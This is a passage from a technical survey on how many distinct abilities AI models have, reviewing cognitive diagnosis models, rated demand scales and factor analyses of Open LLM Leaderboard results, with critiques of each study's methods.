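Each HarmBench item had one human-assigned label, which determined which factor it could load on. A Q-matrix extends this idea to items that need several skills. It has one row per item and one column per skill, with a 1 where the item requires the skill and a 0 where it doesn't. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) describes these entries as binary factor loadings. A Q-matrix shows which loadings are nonzero, as a sparse loading matrix does, but not how large they are.

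| Item | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Solve an equation for x | 1 | 0 |
| Find an angle in a triangle | 0 | 1 |
| Find where a line meets a circle | 1 | 1 |

Analysts can write this table themselves, estimate it from the responses, or do some of both.

### Yes-or-no skills

Cognitive diagnosis models combine a Q-matrix with skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. AI model i has a profile α_i of K ones and zeros, one for each skill. Liu and colleagues use a standard version called DINA (deterministic inputs, noisy "and" gate):

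η_ij = α_i1^(q_j1) × α_i2^(q_j2) × … × α_iK^(q_jK)

P(Y_ij = 1) = c_j if η_ij = 1, and g_j if η_ij = 0

Here q_jk is the Q-matrix entry for item j and skill k. Anything to the power 0 is 1, so skills that the item doesn't need don't affect the product, and η_ij is 1 only if the AI model has every skill the item requires. Such a model passes with probability c_j, and every other model passes with probability g_j, the guessing rate.

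Under DINA, if the line-and-circle item has c = 0.8 and g = 0.2, an AI model with algebra but no geometry passes it 20% of the time, the same as a model with neither skill. In MIRT, strong algebra could partly make up for weak geometry. DINA seems more realistic for mathematics problems in which one missing step ruins the answer.

When skills are yes-or-no, the axes also can't be rotated freely. A 45-degree rotation would change the profile (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), which isn't a list of ones and zeros.

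Skills that go together cause a different problem. Suppose every AI model that has geometry also has algebra. Then, for every model, η is the same for an item that needs only geometry as for an item that needs both, so we can't tell from the responses whether the algebra entry should be 0 or 1. This is a realistic concern for benchmarks because abilities tend to be correlated.

Liu and colleagues rely on a 2023 theorem by Gu and Xu, under which this kind of joint estimation recovers the Q-matrix and the profiles as the numbers of models and items grow. The theorem rules out the problem by assuming that every possible profile occurs among the test-takers. It also assumes that each skill has some items that require only that skill, much like the anchor items in penalised MIRT. With 28 skills there are about 268 million possible profiles. The 2,765 AI models in Liu and colleagues' data could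 cover every profile only if there were 11 skills or fewer.

### Estimating the table with help from item texts

The data come from MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a competition mathematics benchmark. The public leaderboard had results for 4,491 AI models on 1,324 items. Liu and colleagues removed models and items with average accuracy below 5%, which left 2,765 models and 903 items. Unlike most benchmark tables, this one has more models than items, about three per item.

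The researchers first used an embedding model to convert the text of each question and its solution into a long list of numbers, so that items with similar content had similar numbers. They compressed these lists to 20 dimensions and grouped nearby items into clusters, with a penalty for merging items from different official question types, such as algebra and geometry. Requiring at least ten items per cluster gave 28 clusters. Gemini 3 Pro summarised the skill behind each cluster, and they checked its summaries against the cluster's typical keywords. The result was a reference Q-matrix with exactly one skill per item.

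The responses can then change this table. Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. For each AI model and skill, it compares how well the responses fit with the skill switched on and off, and draws the switch at random with the resulting odds.
2. It does the same for each entry of the Q-matrix, but also counts agreement with the reference table in an entry's favour.
3. It counts the passes and failures among AI models with and without all the skills each item requires, and averages these counts with those from earlier rounds. Later rounds get less weight, so the estimates settle down.
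4. It sets c_j to the pass rate among models with all the required skills and g_j to the pass rate among the rest.

Because the algorithm changes one switch at a time, it never has to list all 268 million profiles. In a simulation with 3,000 test-takers, 2,000 items and 30 skills, the algorithm took about seven minutes.

Liu and colleagues gave each reference entry a 90% prior probability of being right, so contradicting one lowers the log prior probability by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. In the fitted model, c averages 0.53 and g averages 0.15. Adding a skill to an item lowers the predicted pass rate from c to g for AI models that lack only that skill. With the average values, each of those models that failed the item adds ln(0.85/0.47), or about 0.59, to the log-likelihood, so four such failures outweigh the prior. With thousands of AI models, the text therefore matters mainly where the responses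 provide little evidence, while with 48 models it would matter much more.

The simulations suggest that fitting the model to the responses can correct errors in the reference table. In the hardest setting, with 500 test-takers, 1,000 items and 30 skills, about 5% of the reference entries were wrong. Only about 20% of the rows would have been completely right before the fit, but 86% were afterward. The skill profiles were harder to recover, and only 51% were completely right. Even this setting had far more test-takers than most benchmark tables have AI models.

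### How interpretable the 28 skills are

The skills' recognisable names, such as "Vector Operations", "Conic Sections" and "Recursive Properties", are weak evidence that AI models differ in those skills, because the names came from clusters of texts before the responses were used. A better test is whether the responses changed the table in sensible ways.

Liu and colleagues discuss 45 items, chosen to cover all the skills. The fit left the skills unchanged for 14 items, added skills to 29, and replaced the original skill on two. Some additions make sense. For example, an item on finding the shortest distance from the origin to a parabola originally had the skill "Range of Functions", and the fit added "Solve Equations", which the solution requires.

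Other added skills are harder to defend. An item about when a system of three equations has a non-trivial solution gained six skills, including "Game Theory with Integers" and "Word Problem with Percentage". Liu and colleagues call several of these noise, as well as some added to four other items. This may be partly because AI models tend to have certain skills together, so adding one of them to an item that already needs the other hardly changes the fit.

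The paper's explanations for added skills can also be generous. The fit added "Game Theory with Integers" to an item about the domain of a square-root function, which the paper justifies as strategic reasoning about distances. A reader could probably find a similar reason for many random additions. A fairer test would mix the fit's additions with random ones and ask mathematicians which skills the item needs.

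According to the fitted pass rates, an AI model with every skill an item requires still fails that item 47% of the time on average. This failure rate is higher on items that fewer models pass (its correlation with the items' pass rates is −0.88). Much of what makes an item hard is therefore missing from its list of skills.

The average of an AI model's 28 estimated skills has a rank correlation of 0.96 with its plain accuracy. Liu and colleagues take this as support for the estimates, but we would expect the same result if the models differed mainly in one continuous ability. Binary skills can approximate a continuous scale when there are 28 of them, with weak models having few and strong models having many. The models do show some differences in which skills they are better at. DeepSeek models average 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but 0.20 on vector operations, while Qwen models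 are fairly even across skills.

Like sparse MIRT, this method uses the responses to help determine which items depend on which skills. Unlike PXL-EM, it doesn't assume that skills are uncorrelated. But the minimum cluster size determines the number of skills, and a different minimum could have given 15 or 50 instead of 28. Liu and colleagues don't compare 28 skills with other numbers or test the fit on held-out responses. The method is therefore closer to a confirmatory fit that uses the data to correct its labels than to an estimator that finds the number of factors.

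### Thirty-five mathematical abilities fixed in advance

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) fix both the abilities and the Q-matrix before fitting the model. Their list of abilities for mathematics has 22 kinds of knowledge, such as number theory and integral calculus, and 13 cognitive processes, such as error diagnosis. A language model proposed abilities for each item and helped organise them, and experts reviewed the whole list. A language model then tagged every item, and experts checked a random 10% of the tagging. Items have between 2.5 and 2.9 tags on average, depending on the benchmark.

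The fit uses a neural version of MIRT with continuous abilities. For each ability that an item requires, it subtracts the item's difficulty from the AI model's ability and multiplies the result by the item's discrimination. A small neural network turns these numbers into a predicted probability of a pass. None of the network's weights can be negative, so a higher ability never lowers that probability.

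Zhang and colleagues tested 41 AI models on three sets of mathematics items. They hid 10% of the items in a set, estimated the abilities from the rest, and predicted each model's results on the hidden ones. They scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that an item the model passed gets a higher prediction than one it failed (0.50 for random guessing).

| Test | AUC for individual AI models |
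|---|---|
| Hidden items from the same benchmark | 0.80–0.89 |
| Items from a different benchmark | 0.77–0.86 |
| One-ability IRT | 0.50 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.50 |

The result across benchmarks is useful because the method needs only an item's tags to make a prediction. However, the comparison with one-ability IRT is not evidence of how many abilities there are, because Zhang and colleagues gave every hidden item the same difficulty and discrimination. A method with one ability then predicts the same chance of a correct answer for every hidden item, so its AUC has to be 0.50.

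A fairer baseline would give each AI model one ability and predict each item's difficulty from its tags. If calculus is harder than arithmetic for every model, this baseline could rank the items well. The 35-ability fit can represent the same pattern by giving every model a lower ability in calculus than in arithmetic. Its high AUC may therefore come largely from differences in difficulty that all the models share, and only a little from differences between the models' profiles.

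The results are also strangely uniform. All 41 AI models have an AUC between 0.83 and 0.87 on the MMLU-Pro mathematics items, which are multiple choice. Some of these models have only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, so we would expect them to guess on many hard questions. Nobody can predict which guesses will succeed, so these models should have noticeably lower AUCs. We would want to know why they don't before relying on the exact numbers.

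### Whether 41 AI models can separate 35 abilities

An unrestricted fit with 35 factors would estimate 36 numbers for each item from only 41 responses, and could reproduce almost any table. The tags make the problem manageable, but the fit then assumes the 35 abilities, so we need separate evidence that they are distinct.

Some of the 35 skills have too few items to be distinct. Two of them, constructing procedures and executing them, have no items in any of the three sets, and four more have between two and five items out of 2,599. But "Synthesis and Evaluation" applies to about 60% of items, so it may be hard to tell apart from general mathematical ability.

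Strongly correlated abilities are hard to separate even when each has many items. Suppose algebra and geometry have 50 items each, AI models' true pass rates on each have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the two rates correlate at 0.9. The true gap between a model's two pass rates then has a standard deviation of about 9 points. For a model that passes half the items, chance adds an error to the observed gap with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so more than half of the variation in observed gaps would be noise. Adding models would not reduce this error as adding items would, but a larger and more varied set of models would help show whether the gaps form a repeatable pattern. Of these 41 models, 20 belong to the Qwen family.

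Zhang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the abilities are valid. For 18 of the 35 abilities, the estimated ability has a rank correlation above 0.7 with accuracy on the matching items in at least two benchmarks. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in every benchmark, 14 have estimates that correlate above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. But a single general ability would produce both results. If the abilities are distinct, geometry in one benchmark should correlate more strongly with geometry than with algebra in another. Zhang and colleagues don't report correlations between different abilities.

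The chemistry results show how little the first test can establish. Of the 58 chemistry abilities, 48 passed at the looser threshold of 0.5. If these results come from the same 41 AI models, as they appear to, no more than 40 abilities could vary independently, because differences among 41 points span at most 40 dimensions. At least eight of the 48 would then be exact combinations of the others. The framework may still be a good way to organise results by topic, but there is no evidence yet that these AI models differ in anything like 35 separate ways.

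### Rating what each item demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what an item demands, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural sciences, instead of taking dimensions from correlations between AI models. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a description and three examples for every level. The scales record how much logic an item needs, whereas a Q-matrix would record only whether it needs any.

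GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Its average agreement with the consensus of five human raters was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The ratings can show what a benchmark requires before anyone runs an AI model on it. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning was also rated as considerably demanding on most of the other scales.

To estimate an AI model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the items where no other demand exceeds the demand on that scale. They plot the model's pass rate at each demand level and fit a falling logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the model passes half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, scores 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences.

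This calculation uses only one AI model's results, so testing other models can't change the result. In the 2026 essay *ADeLe*, the ADeLe Team argue that factor analysis lacks this stability. Factors only reflect differences between AI models, so factor analysis misses any capability that nearly all of them share or lack, and its results can change when a new generation of models arrives. The team also find it inconsistent to describe language models' abilities as jagged while saying that the models have only one to three capabilities. In the *Nature* version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) add that researchers have to interpret factors after finding them, whereas rated demands are defined from the start.

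The ratings also predict results well. For each of 15 AI models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict passes from the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a language model fine-tuned to predict passes from the question text. Both had an average AUC of 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, where chance is 0.50. On tasks missing from the training data, the ratings did slightly better, at 0.81 against 0.79. On entirely new benchmarks, the AUC from the ratings fell to 0.75, but the fine-tuned model's fell much more.

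### Demands that don't separate AI models

A scale can describe items well without describing differences between AI models. Suppose every model has the same attention ability. Items that demand more attention are then harder for all of them, so the ratings help predict failures, but attention isn't a factor. We can write a simple version of this as

P(Y_ij = 1) = σ(θ_i − w_1 D_j1 − w_2 D_j2 − … − w_18 D_j,18)

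where D_jk is the demand of item j on scale k and w_k is its effect on difficulty. This equation uses 18 demands but gives each AI model only one ability. In the notation of MIRT, the ratings explain the intercepts and say nothing about the loadings. More abilities become necessary only if the weights differ between models, for example if harder logic hurts one model much more than another.

Some of Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the 15 models may differ in only a few broad ways, despite having 18 ability scores. They report that the curves for attention, and for recognising the limits of one's knowledge, vary little between AI models, and that six of the dimensions predict passes about as well as the full set. Larger models differ from smaller ones mainly in having more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step do better on logic, mathematics and identifying relevant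 information.

The method for calculating abilities can also make scores on different scales look alike. An item rated 4 on both logic and abstraction, and no higher on any other scale, counts towards both curves. If two scales always had the same rating, their curves would be identical for every AI model, whatever its real strengths. The ratings for two pairs of scales correlate above 0.8 across the items.

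The ADeLe Team's argument partly answers this objection. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI model can do a new job should consider a demand that every current model fails to meet, even though the corresponding capability isn't a factor because current models don't differ on it. But good predictions don't show that the 18 scales are the right ones. The team says the initial choice of scales is "not that relevant" if researchers then use predictive models to select the useful dimensions.

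Researchers could find out which scales also describe differences between AI models by fitting the equation above with shared weights, then letting the weights on one scale at a time vary between models. If varying the logic weights improved predictions on held-out items but varying the attention weights did not, logic would be a candidate factor and attention would be only a source of difficulty.

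## One general factor or several in capability benchmarks

The best data for finding how many ways AI models differ come from thousands of models answering the same questions, and the Open LLM Leaderboard is the largest public source of such data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, ran the leaderboard in two versions and published the models' responses item by item. The first version used six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, and the second used six harder ones and stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Each version covers more than 4,000 models, so every loading is estimated from thousands of responses instead of a few dozen, although many entries are variants of the same base model.

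### One factor behind six abilities

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, shortened the first version of the leaderboard from 28,632 items to 858, using results from 5,055 AI models on all six benchmarks. They first discarded items that nearly every AI model passed and items that barely correlated with their benchmark's total score. They then reduced each benchmark to 350 items, fitted a separate one-ability IRT model to each, and kept the items that best separated AI models at each level of ability. Results on the final set predict an AI model's average leaderboard score with a typical error of 0.58 percentage points.

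This gave every AI model six abilities, one per benchmark. In a factor analysis of these abilities, a single factor explained 79.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.94 with the average score. (The abstract calls this a rank correlation and the results section calls it a Pearson correlation.)

The loadings ranged from 0.77 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 0.97 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor explains 93% of the variance in WinoGrande ability but only 59% in GSM8K ability. Two models with the same general score would therefore typically differ by about 0.9 standard deviations in GSM8K ability, compared with 1.4 for two models picked at random.

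Kipnis and colleagues also tried fitting two abilities per benchmark, but the average error in reconstructing the benchmark scores fell only from 1.03 to 1.02 percentage points. A benchmark can still measure a second ability, because its total score combines everything it measures and the second ability may not help predict that total. Kipnis and colleagues also distinguish between how many abilities a benchmark measures and how many are enough to reconstruct its score.

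The factor analysis also used only six abilities, which is too few to establish a third factor. A three-factor solution would have 15 free loadings, as many as there are correlations, so the analysis could only compare one factor with two.

### Three rotated factors from the same responses

Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, fitted logistic MIRT to the same 5,055 AI models' responses to each of the 858 selected items, about 4.3 million responses in all. They used three factors because the structure was then stable and interpretable across random splits of the data. They fixed the axes with Varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and makes the squared loadings in each column as uneven as possible.

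GSM8K items load most strongly on one factor, which Huang and Gu call quantitative reasoning. Another factor, which they call procedural commonsense, comes mainly from HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense. TruthfulQA items load most strongly on the last factor, misconception resistance. The loadings form clear blocks that follow the benchmarks, which is close to the sparse structure we would want PXL-EM to find.

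The earlier item selection probably helped to produce those blocks, because Kipnis and colleagues had kept the items that were most informative about one ability per benchmark. If a skill mattered for only a small part of MMLU, or for scattered items in several benchmarks, the items that measured it were unlikely to be kept. The three factors are therefore better evidence that the benchmarks differ from one another than that each measures a single ability.

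Finding three factors is also consistent with the general factor, because Varimax tends to split a general factor between several columns. Suppose again that mathematics and coding ability correlate at 0.8. Both rows below describe the same data.

| Axes | Mathematics items | Coding items | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability and a contrast | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.95, −0.32) | 90% and 10% |
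| After Varimax | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.89) | 50% and 50% |

One factor dominates on the first pair of axes, while the second pair gives two equally important skills, and the general ability appears only in each group of items also loading on the other group's factor. We therefore learn little from a statement such as "the largest factor explains 50% of the variance" unless we also know the rotation.

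Huang and Gu's main contribution is a way to quantify the uncertainty in each model's position. For each factor, they list the five AI models with the highest estimates and give an interval for each one's rank. Every interval includes first place, and many span dozens or hundreds of positions.

The intervals are wide partly because they have to hold for all 5,055 models at once, which involves about 12.8 million pairs. If two models each pass about 90% of the 237 GSM8K items, a gap of roughly 5 percentage points would be enough to separate them if we had picked this pair in advance. With the simplest correction for 12.8 million comparisons, we would need roughly 16. Huang and Gu's method is less crude but still cautious. In their simulations, the nominal 95% rank intervals covered all the true ranks in all 200 repetitions. So we can't tell from the data which model is best on a factor, but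 we could still separate many particular pairs.

### Six structures for the second leaderboard

An exploratory fit can't test whether the benchmark labels correspond to real abilities. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested this with confirmatory fits to the second version of the leaderboard. They had 4,287 submissions and six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions that a program can check), MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (multistep reasoning about stories), MMLU-Pro and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They compared six structures:

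- **Independent factors:** each benchmark has its own ability, and these abilities are uncorrelated.
- **One general factor:** a single ability explains everything that the items share.
- **Correlated factors:** each benchmark has its own ability, and any two abilities may correlate.
- **Hierarchical:** each benchmark has its own ability, and a general factor affects the items only through those abilities.
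- **Bifactor:** each item depends directly on a general factor and on a factor for its benchmark, all uncorrelated.
- **Correlated bifactor:** the same as the bifactor structure, except that the benchmark factors may correlate with one another.

The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 items, too many to fit at once. In each of 400 rounds, the researchers drew a small random sample of items from every benchmark and fitted all six structures to it. They then combined the results, so that no conclusion depended on a few unusual items.

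They also controlled for flexibility, because a structure with more factors can fit better even when its grouping of the items is meaningless. In each round, they shuffled the items between benchmarks, keeping the number in each group the same, and fitted the structures again. If a structure fits equally well after shuffling, its good fit does not come from the benchmark labels.

| Structure | RMSEA | CFI, true labels | CFI, shuffled labels | Held-out AUC |
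|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.090 | 0.344 | 0.113 | 0.953 |
| One general factor | 0.059 | 0.760 | – | 0.915 |
| Hierarchical | 0.054 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.938 |
| Correlated factors | 0.054 | 0.804 | 0.779 | 0.731 |
| Bifactor | 0.049 | 0.843 | 0.797 | 0.954 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.043 | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.771 |

Lower is better for RMSEA, and higher is better for CFI and AUC. The AUC values come from a regression over all the rounds. The medians are lower, at 0.91 for the bifactor structure and 0.58 for the correlated bifactor, but the structures rank in the same order.

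Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor structure, which has the best AUC and the second-best fit to the correlations. But its lead in AUC is negligible, since independent factors reach 0.953 and the standard errors are about 0.01.

This near tie makes sense because predicting a response to a MATH item only requires knowing how good the model is at MATH. An independent MATH factor already contains whatever general ability contributes to MATH, so it predicts well without any link to the other benchmarks. We therefore have to look at the correlations between benchmarks, rather than this kind of prediction, to tell whether a general factor exists. The independent structure fits those correlations badly, with a CFI of 0.344.

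### How much the benchmark labels explain

Going from one general factor to the bifactor structure raises the CFI by 0.083. It still rises by 0.037 when the items' benchmark labels are shuffled, so nearly half of the improvement comes from just having more factors. For the correlated bifactor structure, 0.109 of the 0.126 improvement remains after shuffling, so most of it doesn't depend on which benchmark an item belongs to. These figures slightly understate the labels' importance, because a shuffled group still contains some items from the same benchmark.

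The hierarchical structure, like Rivera and colleagues' two-stage design, gives every item in a benchmark the same ratio of general to benchmark-specific loadings, while the bifactor structure lets that ratio vary from item to item. The bifactor structure fits better, which suggests that some items in a benchmark mostly test general ability while others depend more on something specific to that benchmark.

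Hardy and colleagues treat the poor predictions of the two correlated structures as a sign of overfitting. That explanation is hard to accept for the correlated-factors structure. With six benchmarks, it has only nine more parameters than the hierarchical structure, and the two reproduce the correlations almost equally well (0.804 and 0.803). Estimating nine extra parameters from thousands of AI models shouldn't reduce the AUC from 0.938 to 0.731. A problem in estimating the models' factor scores seems more likely.

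In the correlated bifactor model, the general factor and the correlations between the specific factors both describe what the benchmarks have in common, so the two are hard to separate using the data. This is a good reason not to interpret the model's factors, but the AUC of 0.771 isn't good evidence that the structure itself is wrong.

None of the structures fits well by every standard. All except the independent factors have an RMSEA just below the usual maximum of 0.06, but even the correlated bifactor has a CFI below the usual minimum of 0.95. Hardy and colleagues warn that these limits come from much smaller samples.

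### Correlations left over under every structure

Hardy and colleagues looked for local dependence, which is correlation between items that the factors don't explain, to find out where the structures fail. For each pair of items, they calculated how steeply the likelihood would rise if they allowed such a correlation, and estimated its size from the slope. They then averaged over the rounds to see which correlations persisted.

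Such correlations remained under all six structures. The structures generally underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks are related. The largest overestimate was for the relationship between MuSR and IFEval.

Differences in formatting skill could produce leftover correlations of this kind. Suppose AI models differ in how reliably they put answers in the required format, and two items from different benchmarks each load on this skill at 0.3. The skill then adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the correlation between the items. A benchmark-specific factor can't represent this added correlation because the items come from different benchmarks. If the skill affects most items, the general factor will absorb it, and an analyst may then mistake formatting skill for general intelligence. Hardy and colleagues point out that bifactor fits to human data are known to exaggerate general factors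 in this way, and that nobody has studied whether the same happens with AI models.

The reliability estimates show how much we can learn about individual models from the benchmark factors. Reliability is the share of variation in estimated scores that reflects real differences between models.

| Benchmark | Its own factor, independent structure | Its own factor, bifactor structure |
|---|---|---|
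| IFEval | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| BBH | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| GPQA | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| MuSR | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The general factor has a reliability of 0.85 in the bifactor structure. Once it is in the model, only instruction following and competition mathematics stand out clearly. The other four benchmarks may also measure specific abilities, but each round used too few items to rule this out. With ten times as many MMLU-Pro items measuring the same specific ability, the reliability of that measurement would rise from 0.29 to about 0.80, according to the standard formula for lengthening a test.

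### Factor counts from whole-benchmark scores

Most researchers have factored the scores on whole benchmarks or subtasks, which is much easier than fitting thousands of items. The table also includes a principal component analysis, which summarises the scores without treating any of their variation as error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes the three earliest studies and adds a new one.

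| Study | AI models | Scores | How the researchers chose the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and co-authors (2023) | 29 | Tasks in HELM, a broad benchmark suite | Parallel analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | Open LLM Leaderboard tasks | Fit of structures based on human abilities | A general factor and one group factor |
| Ruan and co-authors (2024) | 77 | Seven benchmarks | Accuracy in predicting other tasks | Three components |
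| Kipnis and colleagues | 5,055 | Abilities on six benchmarks | Share of variance explained | One factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks of BBH | Parallel analysis | Five factors |

Burnell and co-authors named their factors language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension explained the most shared variance (33%) and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), which Burnell and co-authors attributed to having only 29 AI models.

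Ilić and Gignac started from a theory of human intelligence that distinguishes abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but they couldn't get a structure with all of these abilities to fit. The structure that fit had a general factor, with an average loading of 0.81, and a second factor that combined reading and writing with subject knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and model size explained about a quarter of the differences between models on this factor.

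In Ruan and co-authors' study, the first component explained about 80% of the variance, but three components best predicted results on new tasks. So a study that reports three components can still have one dominant component.

Kearns used only the BBH subtasks from the second version of the leaderboard. These include detecting sarcasm, tracking shuffled objects and evaluating logical formulas. Correlations between subtasks averaged 0.64. The strongest was 0.93, between two tasks about looking up the attributes of objects, and the weakest was 0.11, between sports knowledge and a puzzle about who is lying.

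### Why the counts differ

An analysis can find a factor only if several of its scores depend on that factor. IFEval is the only instruction-following benchmark in the second version of the leaderboard, so an analysis of the six total scores would treat most of what only IFEval measures as noise. Kearns used 19 scores from one reasoning collection, which could reveal finer distinctions within reasoning but not a factor for following instructions. The findings of five factors within BBH and one factor across six benchmarks can therefore both be correct.

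The first factor explains more of the variance when the AI models differ more in general ability. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general ability with variance 4 and its own specific ability with variance 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.80, and the first factor of six benchmarks explains 83% of the variance. If we keep only models of similar strength, so that the general ability has variance 1 and the specific abilities vary as before, the correlation drops to 0.50 and the share to 58%. The models in Burnell et al. ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters, which makes a strong general factor very likely.

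Parallel analysis also finds more factors when there are more test-takers. By the formula for pure noise, a factor in a table of 4,395 models and 19 subtasks must account for as much variation as 1.14 subtasks to stand out. With 29 models and a similar number of tasks, it would need to account for about four tasks' worth. Kearns could therefore detect factors that Burnell and co-authors would have missed, some of them very small. An analyst who instead goes by share of variance, and stops when one factor explains 80%, will report one factor even if a second clearly stands out from the noise.

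Two studies could also agree on the number of factors but disagree about what they mean. Hardy and colleagues cite *Sloth*, by Polo and co-authors, which describes benchmark results using a few shared skills. One of these skills was called general knowledge, but WinoGrande depended on it eight times as much as MMLU-Pro did, even though WinoGrande tests what pronouns refer to and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

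### Whether the general factor is only model size

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for model size. Human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count, so methods developed for them do not account for model size.

Removing the effect of model size from the subtask scores reduced their average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. We would expect roughly this drop if size explained 31% of the variation in each subtask, because (0.64 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31) is 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance, and parallel analysis then suggested six factors instead of five. So size accounts for part of the general factor, but most of it remains among models of equal size.

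Kearns then fitted four versions of a five-factor model, with and without size as a predictor of the factors and a logistic transformation of the scores. The transformation stretches differences near the floor and the ceiling. One factor explained 72% of the shared variance in the version with neither, while the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% in the version with both. Kearns concludes that including size removed a misleading dominant factor.

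The version with the transformation but without size undermines this conclusion, because its three largest factors explained almost exactly the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The transformation, or the change of axes that came with it, must have split up the dominant factor. A change of axes alone can do this, as in the Varimax example.

The rest of the evidence for including size is mixed. AIC and BIC were better with size included, but CFI and RMSEA were better without it. Kearns also used the factors to predict results on subtasks left out of the fit. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for Ruan and co-authors' components, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask about sequences of events.

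Controlling for model size is useful for studying what training methods contribute, but less useful for describing what a model can do. A larger model may be better at reasoning because of its size, and its users get all of that ability, whatever the cause. Similarly, in a group of children of different ages, age would explain part of a general factor in test scores, but the older children would still know more mathematics.

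### The case for one factor

The best argument for a single factor is that AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and this holds across different sets of benchmarks and different samples. The average correlation between scores was 0.56 in Burnell et al.'s data, 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's, and 0.64 in Kearns's. Even WinoGrande and TruthfulQA, which have little content in common, both load on the general factor that Kipnis et al. found.

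One factor also predicts results nearly as well as several. In Hardy and colleagues' item-level comparison, it reached an AUC of 0.915, only 0.04 below the best structure with seven factors. Krumdick and colleagues' one-factor fit did about as well as their multidimensional one when they tested a new model on only 16 items. For a rough ranking, or for cutting the cost of an evaluation, further factors may not be worth estimating.

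The general factor also rises with model size, a variable external to the benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues regressed all seven bifactor abilities on model size, type of post-training and contributor. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units, and this slope was stable across item samples (reliability 0.97). The slopes for five of the six benchmark factors were between −0.08 and 0.13. The slope for the MMLU-Pro factor was 0.52, which makes sense because larger models can store more facts.

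A general factor can appear even when there is no single underlying ability. Mathematics, coding and factual recall could depend on completely separate mechanisms that all improve with more parameters and training data. Scores on the three would then correlate strongly across models of different sizes, and a factor analysis would find one dominant factor. That factor would correctly summarize how these models differ, but a developer could still improve one ability without the others.

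### What one factor hides

Post-training seems to do that. In the same regression, Hardy and colleagues estimated the effect of using a chat template, which formats a prompt as a turn in a conversation and usually goes with instruction tuning.

| Factor | Effect of a chat template | Reliability of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| General | −0.22 | 0.86 |
| IFEval | 1.82 | 0.99 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
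| MMLU-Pro | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| BBH | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| GPQA | −0.66 | 0.44 |
| MuSR | −1.03 | 0.47 |

The instruction-following factor changes a lot, while the general factor changes slightly in the opposite direction. A single score would average these effects. This difference is stronger evidence for a separate ability than a better fit would be, because the factor responds to something developers deliberately change. Hardy and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning may harm the looser kind of reasoning that MuSR tests, but that effect is much less reliable. The data are also observational, and a template changes the prompt, so part of the gain on IFEval may come from the format of the test.

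The difference between one factor and several matters most among the best models. Hardy and colleagues ranked AI models by their estimated general factor and compared the result with the leaderboard's own ranking. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth were also in the top tenth by general factor. However, only one of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by general factor. Models at the very top of an average may rank there because of a specific strength, tuning for the benchmarks or luck. Someone choosing between leading models needs to distinguish these causes, which can't be done with the general factor.

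All of this evidence comes from openly available models from before the leaderboard closed. According to Kearns, its maintainers closed it because the six benchmarks didn't assess the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models. An ability that no item tests can't appear as a factor, so a single dominant factor on this leaderboard doesn't rule out a separate factor for long agentic tasks.

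## How few and closely related models affect the number of factors

The Open LLM Leaderboard supplied results for thousands of AI models, but studies of newer models usually include fewer than 200. The number of factors an analyst finds depends on how many models are in the data and how many of them are really different from one another.

### Twenty-nine AI models on Humanity's Last Exam

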